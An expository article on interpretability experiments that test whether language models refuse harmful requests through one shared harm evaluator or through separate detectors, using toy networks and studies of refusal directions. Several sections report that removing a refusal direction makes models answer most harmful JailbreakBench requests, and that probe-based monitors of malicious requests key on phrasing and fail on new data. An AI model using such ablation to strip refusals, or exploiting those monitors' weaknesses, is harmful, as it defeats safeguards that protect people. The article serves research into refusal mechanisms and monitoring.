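# One internal evaluator or many detectors with a shared output: how interpretability experiments tell them apart

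## The question and the interpretability methods used to answer it

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, and developers train the chat versions to refuse requests that would cause harm. A chat model will refuse to explain how to prepare a poison, and it will also refuse to write a letter that falsely accuses a neighbour of theft, often in nearly the same words. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical example, in which Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, refuses to write an article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin, on the ground that it cannot defame people. These harms have little in common, since a poison endangers a life and a defamatory letter damages a reputation by means of a false statement. Because the model refuses in both cases, it is natural to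 ask whether the same internal process produces both refusals.

Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's internal computations as well as its outputs, has tools for investigating whether the network has one internal evaluator or many detectors with a shared output. But many of its most common experiments give the same result in either case.

### Three hypotheses

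An *evaluative representation* is an internal state of a model that tracks how good, bad or harmful something is across different kinds of case. The *shared evaluator* hypothesis holds that the model computes one such representation from many kinds of input and that several later processes use it. Refusal would be one of these processes, and others might include adding a warning to an answer or responding when a user asks whether an act is wrong.

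> poison request, defamation request → one assessment of harm → refusal, warnings, moral judgements

Training may instead have produced separate detectors, such as one for poisons, another for defamation and another for stolen card numbers, each with its own triggers and all contributing to one refusal signal. Under this *detector patchwork* hypothesis, the network does not represent poison and defamation as instances of one category at any point before the refusal signal.

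> poison request → poison detector → refusal signal
>
> defamation request → defamation detector → refusal signal

The *aggregator* hypothesis lies between these two. It holds that separate detectors feed one general "harmful request" variable, which the model uses for little besides refusal. Unlike a patchwork, such a model has a common state before the signal to refuse. But it could refuse to write the defamatory letter and then use quite different mechanisms to answer the question "Is defamation wrong?"

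> poison detector, defamation detector → "harmful request" → refusal

In each diagram the last arrow stands for a *readout*, the later part of the network that turns internal signals into a particular behaviour. The hypotheses are idealisations, and a real network could mix them.

### Why the difference matters

Developers train a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by adjusting it to prefer a refusal over a compliant answer. No set of examples covers every harm, so a great deal depends on how the model handles kinds of harm missing from its training, such as a new type of fraud that uses cloned voices. A model with a shared evaluator would refuse if the evaluator registered the fraud as harmful, while a model with many separate detectors would refuse only if the request happened to activate one of them. However, a distortion in a shared evaluator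 would affect everything that depends on it, whereas a broken defamation detector would not affect the poison detector.

The difference also affects monitoring. Several research groups have proposed catching malicious requests with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from a network's internal activity. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models. The probes were right more than 98 percent of the time on new requests from the training datasets, but their accuracy ranged from 43 percent down to zero on two collections of harmful requests from elsewhere. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the grammar, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", the probes flagged most of the harmless rewrites as malicious. A statistical filter that counts words and short phrases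 did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, which suggests that the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words.

This is stronger evidence against those probes than against a shared evaluator. A classifier trained to separate two datasets will use whatever separates them most easily, which here was phrasing. If a model does have an evaluative representation, there is some reason to expect a monitor that reads it to work on unfamiliar harms, but no reason to expect that of a monitor that reads the poison detector.

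A further question is whether the model "evaluates" anything. Some theories of moral responsibility rely heavily on the idea of evaluation. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), the philosopher Angela Smith, drawing on T. M. Scanlon, holds that a person is responsible for something if and only if it is rationally connected to her evaluative judgements. It then makes sense to ask her to justify it, but not to ask her to justify her height or heartbeat. She need not be aware of the judgement. Someone with sincere egalitarian beliefs may still treat a stranger's race as a reason for distrust, and Smith thinks she must answer for that. David Shoemaker, whom Smith is answering in the essay, objects that our deepest attachments reflect on us without resting on any evaluative judgement. Smith replies that they do rest on reasons, such as a shared history. She writes about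 people, and her argument doesn't show that a network could have judgements. But if we extend her theory to models, it matters whether a refusal comes from something like an assessment of reasons or from a reaction to the word "poison". Finding many separate detectors would not by itself rule out such an assessment, because Smith's condition doesn't require judgements to form a unified whole. She allows that one person can fear spiders and also judge them harmless, and she holds the person answerable for both attitudes.

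### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them through a stack of *layers*. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. This list starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads it and adds its own output to it. Attention components bring in information from earlier positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. The numbers at a given layer and position are called *activations*.

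The choice of token position matters because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "How do I make a poison?", the activations at the question mark can contain information about the poison, but the activations at "make" contain none.

Much of the research assumes that a concept corresponds to a *direction*, a line in the space of activations, and that how far an activation lies along that line measures how strongly the concept is present. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. One common way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another, which gives a *difference-in-means direction*.

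In a made-up residual stream with only two numbers, French prompts might average (5, 2) and English prompts (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so the direction runs along the first number. A new prompt at (4, 7) lies 4 units along it, closer to the French average than the English one, so it looks French. But the subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two sets. If all the French prompts were also questions and none of the English ones were, the direction would mix being French with being a question. A probe trained on the same data might learn to label a prompt French when its first number is above 3, and it would have the same problem.

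*Steering* adds a direction to the model's activations. If this moves an English prompt from (1, 6) to (5, 6) and the model then answers in French, the direction can cause French answers. *Ablation* removes a direction from the activations. If this moves a French prompt from (4, 7) to (0, 7) and the model stops answering in French, its French answer depended on the direction.

But zero is an unusual value, well below what an average English prompt produces. An *interchange intervention* avoids this problem by taking the replacement from a real run of the model. For example, we can copy the first number, 1, from a run on an English prompt, changing (4, 7) to (1, 7), and see which outputs change with it. If the answer changes language but keeps its topic, the first number acts as a variable for language.

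Arditi and colleagues used steering and ablation on 13 open chat models and found in each a single direction that controls refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be a model's only or complete representation of refusal.

Unlike the methods above, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not require the researcher to decide in advance which concept to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training rewards it for reconstructing the activation accurately and, in the standard version, penalises it for using many directions or using them strongly. Each direction in the dictionary is called a *feature*, and researchers usually label it by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature that activates on passages about arsenic, cyanide and ricin might be labelled "poisons". The label is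 a guess about what the feature represents. The choice of dictionary also affects which features there are to label, because a larger dictionary can split one broad feature into several narrow ones.

An *attribution graph* shows, for one prompt, which features contributed to which others and to the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace the MLP neurons, then traced the connections between them. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas contribute to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer.

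Because the graph describes the copy, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". They report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successful cases.

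In the Dallas case, the two-step route through Texas existed alongside a shortcut to the answer. Refusal could work similarly, with a general assessment of harm and a few narrow detectors both active on a single request.

### Present, used and shared

A model can contain information about harm without using it, and it can use that information without several processes sharing the same copy.

A successful probe shows that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, points out that early work largely assumed the model did. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a counterexample, a small network that outputs the sum of three numbers. Given 2, 3 and 4, one internal unit holds the sum of the first two numbers (5), another holds the third number (4), and another holds the sum of all three (9). A probe can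 read the 5 and the 4 perfectly, but the output comes entirely from the unit that holds 9, so changing the other two has no effect on it.

To show that the model *uses* the information, researchers have to intervene on its internal states. If changing a state changes the behaviour, the state has some causal influence, though Barez and colleagues warn that steering can alter several features at once or work through pathways the model does not ordinarily use. It is harder to interpret a case where removing a state changes nothing, because the model may have been using that state and a duplicate elsewhere may have taken over.

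Showing *shared* use requires still more evidence. A model could compute the harmfulness of a request twice, once in the middle layers for refusal and once in later layers for answering moral questions. The two results would agree on almost every prompt. A probe would find harmfulness in both places, and intervening on either copy would change some behaviour. All of these experiments would give the results that the shared evaluator hypothesis predicts, even though the model has no shared evaluator.

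Evidence for a shared evaluator has to cover several kinds of input and several kinds of behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a philosophy paper, proposes that a representation is belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across domains and used to guide behaviour. It cites truth probes that scored above 80 percent on common facts but fell to between 40 and 60 percent once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Those probes had detected something narrower than truth, and a harm probe tested only on requests for weapons could be narrow in the same way.

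Testing which behaviours a state affects matters most for telling an aggregator from an evaluator. Suppose a researcher finds an internal state that is active on poison requests and copies its value into the model's run on a request for a thank-you letter. If the state is a shared assessment of harm, the model should refuse to write the letter, and it should also call the letter wrong when asked for a moral opinion with the same value copied in. If the state is an aggregator, the model should refuse but its moral opinion should not change. A researcher who measured only refusal couldn't distinguish these cases, or tell either from a patchwork in which the copied state was the refusal signal itself.

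## Two toy networks that the same experiment cannot tell apart

Two quite different mechanisms can give the same experimental results. The two imaginary networks below are an example simple enough to work through by hand. One has a shared evaluator and the other is a detector patchwork. Both refuse requests about poisons, defamation and stolen card numbers, and answer everything else.

Each network has a residual stream of four numbers, one for each of the directions u, e₁, e₂ and e₃. The directions are *orthonormal*, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. Harmless prompts are at the origin, where all four numbers are zero.

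For a harmful request in category i, network A writes u + eᵢ, where u is a general assessment of harm and eᵢ records the topic. Refusal depends only on u. Network B writes only eᵢ, and its refusal depends on the sum of the three e numbers, so each detector contributes separately.

| Prompt | Network A (shared evaluator) | Network B (patchwork) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
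| Poison | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Defamation | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Stolen card numbers | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Refusal reading | first number | sum of the last three |

In both networks the refusal reading is 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, so nobody could tell the networks apart by how they respond to requests.

### Experiments that both networks pass

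Suppose a researcher computes a difference-in-means direction from harmful and harmless prompts. In network A this gives (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and in network B it gives (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). To remove a direction v from an activation x, she subtracts the part of x that lies along v:

> x′ = x − [(x · v) / (v · v)] v

Here x · v is the dot product, which we get by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For a poison request in network A, x · v is 1 + ⅓ = 4/3, and v · v is also 4/3. The fraction is therefore 1, so the researcher subtracts all of v, which leaves (0, ⅔, −⅓, −⅓). Because the first number is now 0, the refusal reading falls from 1 to 0.

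In network B, x · v and v · v are both ⅓, so she again subtracts all of v and is left with (0, ⅔, −⅓, −⅓). The last three numbers add up to zero, so the reading falls from 1 to 0 here too. The same happens with the other two categories.

Adding the average direction to a harmless prompt also makes both networks refuse it. In A the first number becomes 1, and in B the last three numbers become ⅓ each and add up to 1. A probe with a cut-off at 0.5 can separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly in either network, using the first number in A and the sum of the last three in B.

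These are small versions of the experiments that Arditi and colleagues ran on real chat models. We would expect both network A and network B to have a single direction that controls refusal, so finding one doesn't tell them apart. Building the direction from more kinds of refusal doesn't help. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) broadly suppressed refusal by removing one direction built from 11 kinds, but we would expect that result from either network too.

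Finding a "general harm" direction doesn't help either. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, computed one from harmful requests in 11 categories, each paired with a similar harmless request. But such a direction is an average, which can be computed whether or not the network uses it. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely the average matches each category's own direction. It is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with each category direction in network A and 0.58 in network B. A researcher who didn't know in advance which figure to expect could easily take 0.58 as a sign of something shared.

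Network B's result depends on negative numbers cancelling positive ones. Units in many neural networks output zero when their input is negative. If B's detectors did that, removing the average direction would leave a reading of ⅔, and whether the network still refused would depend on its threshold.

This ambiguity also occurs in trained networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small ones and found many circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations, even under strict causal criteria. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a problem of identifiability, the statistical term for whether the data can single out one explanation, and notes that explanations which agree on the observed data can diverge on new data. To choose between networks A and B, we therefore need an experiment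 that gives different results for each.

### Removing one category's direction from another category's prompt

In one such experiment, the researcher computes the difference-in-means direction for poison requests alone, then removes it while the network processes a request for a defamatory letter.

In network A, the poison direction is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the defamation request is at (1, 0, 1, 0). Their dot product is 1, and the dot product of the poison direction with itself is 2, so she subtracts half the poison direction from the request. This leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1, 0), and the refusal reading falls from 1 to 0.5. In network B, the poison direction is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the defamation request is at (0, 0, 1, 0). Their dot product is 0, so there is nothing to subtract and the reading stays at 1.

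Removing the poison direction lowers the defamation reading in network A because that direction contains u, on which both refusals depend. The size of the drop depends on how strong u is relative to the topic component. If network A wrote 3u + eᵢ, the reading would fall by 90 percent. The result to look for is any drop in one category's reading when the other's direction is removed, particularly between harms that have little else in common. Defamation and fraud both involve false statements, so a patchwork with a detector for falsehood would also show transfer between them, which makes transfer from poison to defamation more informative.

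Measuring the effect on refusal is safer than inferring it from the angle between two directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one of two orthogonal directions could change how strongly the other appeared later in the network. Under its stricter criterion, *representational independence*, removing either direction must leave the other's presence unchanged throughout the layers studied. A measured effect can still mislead if it occurs through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

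### Why cosine similarity is weaker evidence

A quicker test would be to compare the category directions without intervening. The poison and defamation directions have a cosine of 0.5 in network A, because they share u and differ in topic, and a cosine of 0 in network B. A cosine of 0.5 might therefore seem to indicate a shared evaluator.

But network B puts harmless prompts at the origin, as if they had no topic, while real harmless prompts are about something, such as cooking or yoga. Network C is a patchwork that treats harmless prompts as a fourth topic. Its first number represents that topic, so harmless prompts are at (1, 0, 0, 0), poison requests at (0, 1, 0, 0) and defamation requests at (0, 0, 1, 0). Refusal still depends on the sum of the last three numbers.

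The category directions are differences from the harmless average, so the poison direction is now (−1, 1, 0, 0) and the defamation direction is (−1, 0, 1, 0). Their cosine is 0.5, the same as in network A. Harmless, poison and defamation prompts are equally far apart, so they form an equilateral triangle. The two category directions are the sides that start from the harmless corner, so they meet at 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5.

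Equally distant topics are a realistic case. The corners of a *simplex*, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron, can all be the same distance apart, and *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work showing that networks trained to classify inputs place the categories at such corners in their final layer. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found a roughly similar arrangement of languages from the same family inside language models. Researchers should therefore compare the cosines they measure between real harm categories with 0.5 as well as with 0.

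Brain researchers have run into the same problem, because they often subtract a control condition's activity pattern from other patterns before comparing them. Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues (2011) showed in *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations* that noise in the control pattern makes all the other patterns look alike, since the same noise is subtracted from each. In network C, the shared component is the harmless topic itself rather than noise, so collecting more data would not remove it.

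Subtracting the average of all the conditions creates a different distortion. *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* explains that the subtraction expresses each condition relative to all the others, which introduces new dependencies between them. If we subtract the average harmful activation from each category in our three toy networks, the cosine between any two categories becomes −0.5 in every network.

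The cross-category removal does better. In network C, the poison direction (−1, 1, 0, 0) has a dot product of zero with the defamation request (0, 0, 1, 0), so removing that direction leaves the refusal reading at 1, as in network B.

This result holds for the usual form of ablation, which sets the activation's component along the direction to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that this is not guaranteed to put the activation anywhere meaningful. In network C, zero is halfway between harmless and poison prompts along the poison direction. Removing that direction from a poison request lowers the poison reading only to 0.5, and removing the average harmful direction lowers it only to 0.75.

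A researcher might instead set the component to its average value on harmless prompts. In network C, this lowers the poison reading to 0 and the defamation reading to 0.5, the same as in network A. Measured from that average, A and C have the same lengths, angles and readings, so no linear removal relative to it can distinguish them. If C's detectors output zero for negative inputs, however, the defamation reading stays at 1 and the networks can be distinguished again. A cross-category result is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which kind of removal they used.

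### Testing before the signals converge

The choice of layer matters just as much. Network B's detectors all feed refusal, so some layer must combine their signals. Suppose a later layer adds up the detectors' outputs and writes the total into the first number of the residual stream, which B had left at zero. A poison request is now at (1, 1, 0, 0) and a defamation request at (1, 0, 1, 0), the same activations as in network A. If refusal depends on the first number, removing the poison direction lowers that number from 1 to 0.5 for a defamation request.

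If the final layers keep only the refusal signal, both requests end up at (1, 0, 0, 0). Removing either category's direction then reduces both readings to 0, which is full transfer. The experiment has found the shared output signal, which is part of all three hypotheses.

Researchers therefore have to run the test before the point where the signals converge. Arditi and colleagues removed their direction at every layer and every token position, which would include the layers after any convergence.

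Testing at too early a layer can also mislead. Before network A computes u, it may represent only topics, just like network B, so a lack of transfer in the first few layers is weak evidence for a patchwork. It is better to repeat the test at each layer, check that removing a category's own direction lowers that category's reading, and look for transfer before anything that already amounts to a decision to refuse.

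In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the cross-category test on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used five categories of request, including copyright, sexual content and deception, and represented each category by two directions instead of one. They then removed one category's directions and measured how much the model's preference for refusing over complying changed on requests from another category.

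In the three smaller models, removing another category's directions had on average 91 to 96 percent as much effect as removing the category's own, while removing random directions had almost none. These averages cover the last 12 layers, where a patchwork would also have converged, so they are weaker evidence for something shared than they look. The directions also came from pairs of prompts that contained the same request but different instructions, one to comply and the other to follow safety policies strictly. They therefore probably reflect the decision to refuse more than what is harmful about the request, which makes it harder still to draw a conclusion about harm.

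Sharma and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They found that category directions overlapped heavily, largely because of a shared decision signal. After they removed that signal, the overlap varied much more between pairs. The remaining overlap predicted the effect of an intervention poorly, with correlations of 0.43, 0.16 and 0.21 in the three smaller models.

The effects were also lopsided. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, removing the directions for deceptive requests strongly affected requests for sexual content, but removing the directions for sexual content had little effect on deceptive requests. A shared signal can produce this imbalance if some categories write it more strongly. If poison requests wrote 2u + e₁ in network A and defamation requests wrote u + e₂, removing the poison direction would lower the defamation reading by 80 percent, but removing the defamation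 direction would lower the poison reading by only 50 percent. Network B would show the same imbalance after its signals had converged.

In the larger models, transfer between categories was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle and later ones. Separate detectors that converge would produce this pattern, and so would a shared evaluator computed midway through the network.

Measuring at a late layer can also create a spurious effect. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used interchange interventions on Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 16, copying in harmful content raised the refusal signal, but replacing harmful content with harmless content had no consistent effect, so the model seemed able to start refusing but not to stop. At layer 12, this asymmetry was not distinguishable from zero. The model had apparently computed the refusal before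 layer 16, so replacing the content there could not reverse it.

Park and colleagues provide some evidence about how signals combine between layers. They took each category's harm direction and removed the part along the general harm direction, leaving a "category residual" at right angles to it. In networks A and B, the poison residual is (0, ⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and adding it to a harmless prompt gives a refusal reading of 0. In the three real models they tested, however, some residuals caused refusals on their own, and most increased the general harm signal at later layers more than random directions did.

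Neither toy network predicts this as it stands. But a patchwork would produce refusals from residuals if its detectors output zero for negative inputs, because nothing would then cancel the poison detector's ⅔. A shared evaluator could also produce them if a later layer computed it from category signals.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The result of the cross-category test depends heavily on the layer and the type of removal, so it helps to combine the test with others that have different weaknesses.

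The most direct addition to the experiment is a test on a kind of harm that was not used to find the direction. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on harmless, poison and defamation prompts, then tries it on a request for stolen card numbers. The probe uses the average harmful direction, with a cut-off halfway between the harmful and harmless scores. In network A, it correctly labels the new request harmful because the request also contains u. In network B, it scores the request at zero and labels it harmless.

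Neuroscientists call this *cross-condition generalisation*. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* contrasts it with ordinary probe testing, where the probe is trained on examples from every condition. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* applies it to value signals in the brain by training a classifier to tell high from low value for options on the left and testing it on options on the right. As "semi-orthogonal" in the title suggests, the value signals for the two positions can be partly shared.

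In network C, the same probe correctly labels the stolen-card request as harmful, but only because the request is unlike the familiar harmless topic. It would give the same score to a harmless prompt on an unfamiliar topic, so the test needs unfamiliar harmless prompts as well as unfamiliar harmful ones.

A probe's failure can also be misleading. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance on moral dilemmas, which differ in style from the probes' training texts. The underlying directions still ranked pairs of texts correctly more than 90 percent of the time, so the probes failed because the cut-off had shifted.

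Another test is to measure a second output, such as an explicit judgement about whether a request is harmful. If both outputs depend on u, removing the poison direction from a defamation request should weaken both. Park and colleagues measured harm judgements and refusals after adding category residuals to harmless instructions, and sometimes the two did not rise together. In Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the rate at which the model judged an instruction harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1 percent of the time. The residual for illegal activity raised harm judgements by just 5.1 points but caused refusals 7.1 percent of the time. A single quantity that both outputs used in the same way would not produce that reversal. However, the general harm direction had already been removed, so the result is evidence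 only against a shared use of these residuals.

The hypotheses also predict different ways of weighing facts for and against a request, although this prediction rests on reasoning alone. For example, a letter accusing a neighbour of theft is worse if it goes to his employer, and less bad if he has agreed to it as part of a play. A shared evaluator could combine these facts into one assessment, and consent should then have a similar effect on very different requests, such as one to track someone's location.

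A mitigating fact that lowers the assessment across many categories and changes the model's moral judgement along with its refusals would be stronger evidence of a single evaluator than several weak signs of harm adding up to a refusal. The second result would not be enough, because network B also adds its detectors' outputs. For example, a request that half-activates its poison detector and half-activates its defamation detector gets a reading of 1.

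Finally, researchers can train a model on one category and test whether its responses to the others change. Suppose training changes only the weights of the refusal readout, and one small step on a poison request changes them in proportion to that request's activation. In network A, the change is a multiple of (1, 1, 0, 0), so the defamation reading moves half as far as the poison reading. In network B, the change is a multiple of (0, 1, 0, 0), so the defamation reading doesn't move. After convergence, though, the effect of training would spread to other categories in network B too.

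Experiments that remove weights have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), deleting weights identified from one category of harmful output substantially reduced harmful output in the others. This suggests that the categories share machinery for writing harmful text, but that machinery could exist without any shared assessment of harm.

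| Test | Shared evaluator | Aggregator | Detector patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-category transfer | Removing one category's direction weakens refusal of unrelated harms, before any refusal signal has formed | No transfer between the detectors, but transfer once they feed the "harmful request" variable | No transfer until the detectors feed the refusal signal itself |
| A held-out kind of harm | A direction found from other harms picks it out, and does not pick out unfamiliar harmless topics | The general variable registers it only if an existing detector responds | Missed unless it resembles a harm that already has a detector |
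| A second output, such as an explicit judgement | Refusal and judgement change together | Refusal changes and judgement largely does not | Refusal changes and judgement largely does not |
| Mitigating against aggravating facts | Facts of different kinds offset one another, and both refusal and judgement reflect the balance | Facts may offset one another for refusal, without a matching change in judgement | Each detector responds to facts about its own kind of case |
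| Training on one category | Can spread to other categories and to judgement | Can spread to refusal in other categories, with little effect on judgement | Stays within the category unless training changes the refusal signal |

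## One direction that turns refusal on and off

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models, and much of the debate about what causes refusal goes back to that experiment. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. When the researchers removed the direction, the models answered most of the harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

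### How the direction was chosen and tested

For each model, Arditi and colleagues recorded activations on 128 harmful instructions from public test collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They then computed a candidate difference-in-means direction for each layer at each of several positions near the end of the prompt.

They chose the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful requests, provided that adding it to harmless requests caused refusals and that removing it barely changed the model's answers to harmless requests. They left out the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might simply suppress the word that opens a typical refusal. These conditions can be hard to meet. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues repeated the procedure on newer models, and in Qwen2.5 7B only one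 combination of layer and position passed.

The selection method affects what the result can show, because a search for the direction with the greatest effect on refusal may well find one close to the point where refusal is determined, whatever happens in earlier layers.

Arditi and colleagues tested the chosen directions on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories of misuse. Their *refusal score* is the share of responses that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Their *safety score* is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, judges harmless. They used both because a model can omit the stock phrases and still produce a harmless response, for example if it misunderstands the request. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing the direction lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. After the removal, roughly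 one response in seven contained no stock phrase but was still judged harmless.

In the opposite test, the researchers added the direction at one layer while the models processed harmless requests. Gemma 7B then refused to list three benefits of yoga for physical health.

### What could feed the channel

These results support the claim that refusal passes through a narrow channel in these models. The channel is narrow in that the experiment removes only one dimension from the residual stream, which has thousands in a mid-sized model. The same channel carries refusals for requests as different as fraud and violence, and later work extended this finding to 11 kinds of refusal, some unrelated to harm.

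But the results are compatible with all three hypotheses, so they don't show what feeds the channel. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and note that it might represent something like harm or danger, or have no simple interpretation. They also describe their work as showing that such a direction exists, not how best to find it.

Another of their measurements suggests that the direction encodes more than a command to refuse. They took the directions from chat models and tested them in the corresponding base models, which were trained to predict text but not to refuse. The directions already separated harmful from harmless instructions there, so fine-tuning seems to have linked refusal to something the model already represented.

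The refusal direction could represent harm in general, which would favour a single internal evaluator. But it could also represent the vocabulary of crime, or be an average of separate representations of poison, fraud and defamation.

If the direction were part of a shared evaluator, we would expect removing it to affect behaviours other than refusal. Removing it had little effect on most general tests of ability, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The lower scores could suggest a shared evaluator, although Arditi and colleagues point out that the test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse.

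Wollschläger and colleagues weakened this evidence by finding directions that control refusal about as well but affect TruthfulQA less. They started from a random direction, rather than averaging activations, and adjusted it step by step until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them while leaving answers to harmless requests almost unchanged.

| Model | Harmful answers: unmodified | Averaged direction removed | Optimised direction removed | TruthfulQA: unmodified | Averaged direction removed | Optimised direction removed |
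|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.4 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |

The figures for harmful answers are percentage success rates on JailbreakBench, scored by an automated judge, and the TruthfulQA figures are test scores. The columns for the averaged direction show that the original result holds in newer models, though less strongly in the smallest.

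Across the seven models tested, the optimised directions did 40 percent less damage to TruthfulQA scores, on average, than the directions found by averaging. At least part of the original damage must therefore have come from something that averaging had mixed in and that refusal did not need. Some damage remained even though the optimisation penalised changes to harmless answers, so the directions may still have a role beyond refusal.

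### From one direction to a cone

If a random starting point can lead to a direction that controls refusal, there may be many such directions. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for whole regions of them.

A *concept cone* is the set of directions made by mixing a few basis directions in non-negative amounts. With two basis directions at right angles, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. With three, it resembles the corner of a room where two walls meet the floor. Negative amounts are excluded because a basis direction multiplied by a negative number would point away from refusal. Every direction in a refusal cone should control refusal by itself, both when added and when removed.

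Wollschläger and colleagues checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. They found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions rose, and did so faster in the smaller Qwen models than in the larger ones. In Gemma 2 2B, going beyond four dimensions brought no further benefit.

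The phrase "a single direction" is wrong if it means that only one direction works. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, used a different search method and also found several dimensions in Qwen2.5 and in Qwen 3, a family of reasoning models. Researchers don't yet know how the regions found by different methods relate to one another.

A single refusal variable can produce a cone with several dimensions, so finding such a cone doesn't show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. For example, a model might have two numbers in its residual stream, with refusal depending only on the first and harmful requests at (1, 0). The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Every mixture of them in the cone has a positive first number, so adding any of these directions pushes the model towards refusal.

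Removing any of these directions also stops refusal. Removing (1, 1) from a harmful request leaves (0.5, −0.5), removing (1, −1) leaves (0.5, 0.5), and removing any mixture of the two lowers the first number to 0.5 or less. If the model refuses only when that number is above 0.5, every direction in the cone passes both tests, even though the model has one refusal variable and the second number has no effect.

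In this kind of model, the cone's edge directions also become weaker as dimensions are added. Each contains only part of the refusal variable, and in a five-dimensional cone, removing the weakest one could lower the variable by at most a fifth. This fits the decline that Wollschläger and colleagues observed, but so does the other explanation, because a model with only a few separate mechanisms would also run out of good directions.

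*From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports similar cones for whether a model treats a statement as true or false, and leaves open what the individual dimensions mean. If such searches also find cones for truth, finding one for refusal may not reveal much that is specific to refusal.

### Independent directions and a common readout

Perpendicular directions can still influence each other in later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues also searched for refusal directions that are representationally independent. They repeated the optimisation and added a penalty if removing one direction changed how strongly the other was present. They found a direction independent of the averaged one, then another independent of both, and so on. Each controlled refusal much better than a random direction, though the later ones tended to be weaker.

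In Gemma 2 2B, refusal fell further with each of these directions that was removed, and removing four or more together reduced it more than removing the averaged direction did. But removing several averaged directions from different layers did not reduce refusal further. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal and that several mechanisms are involved.

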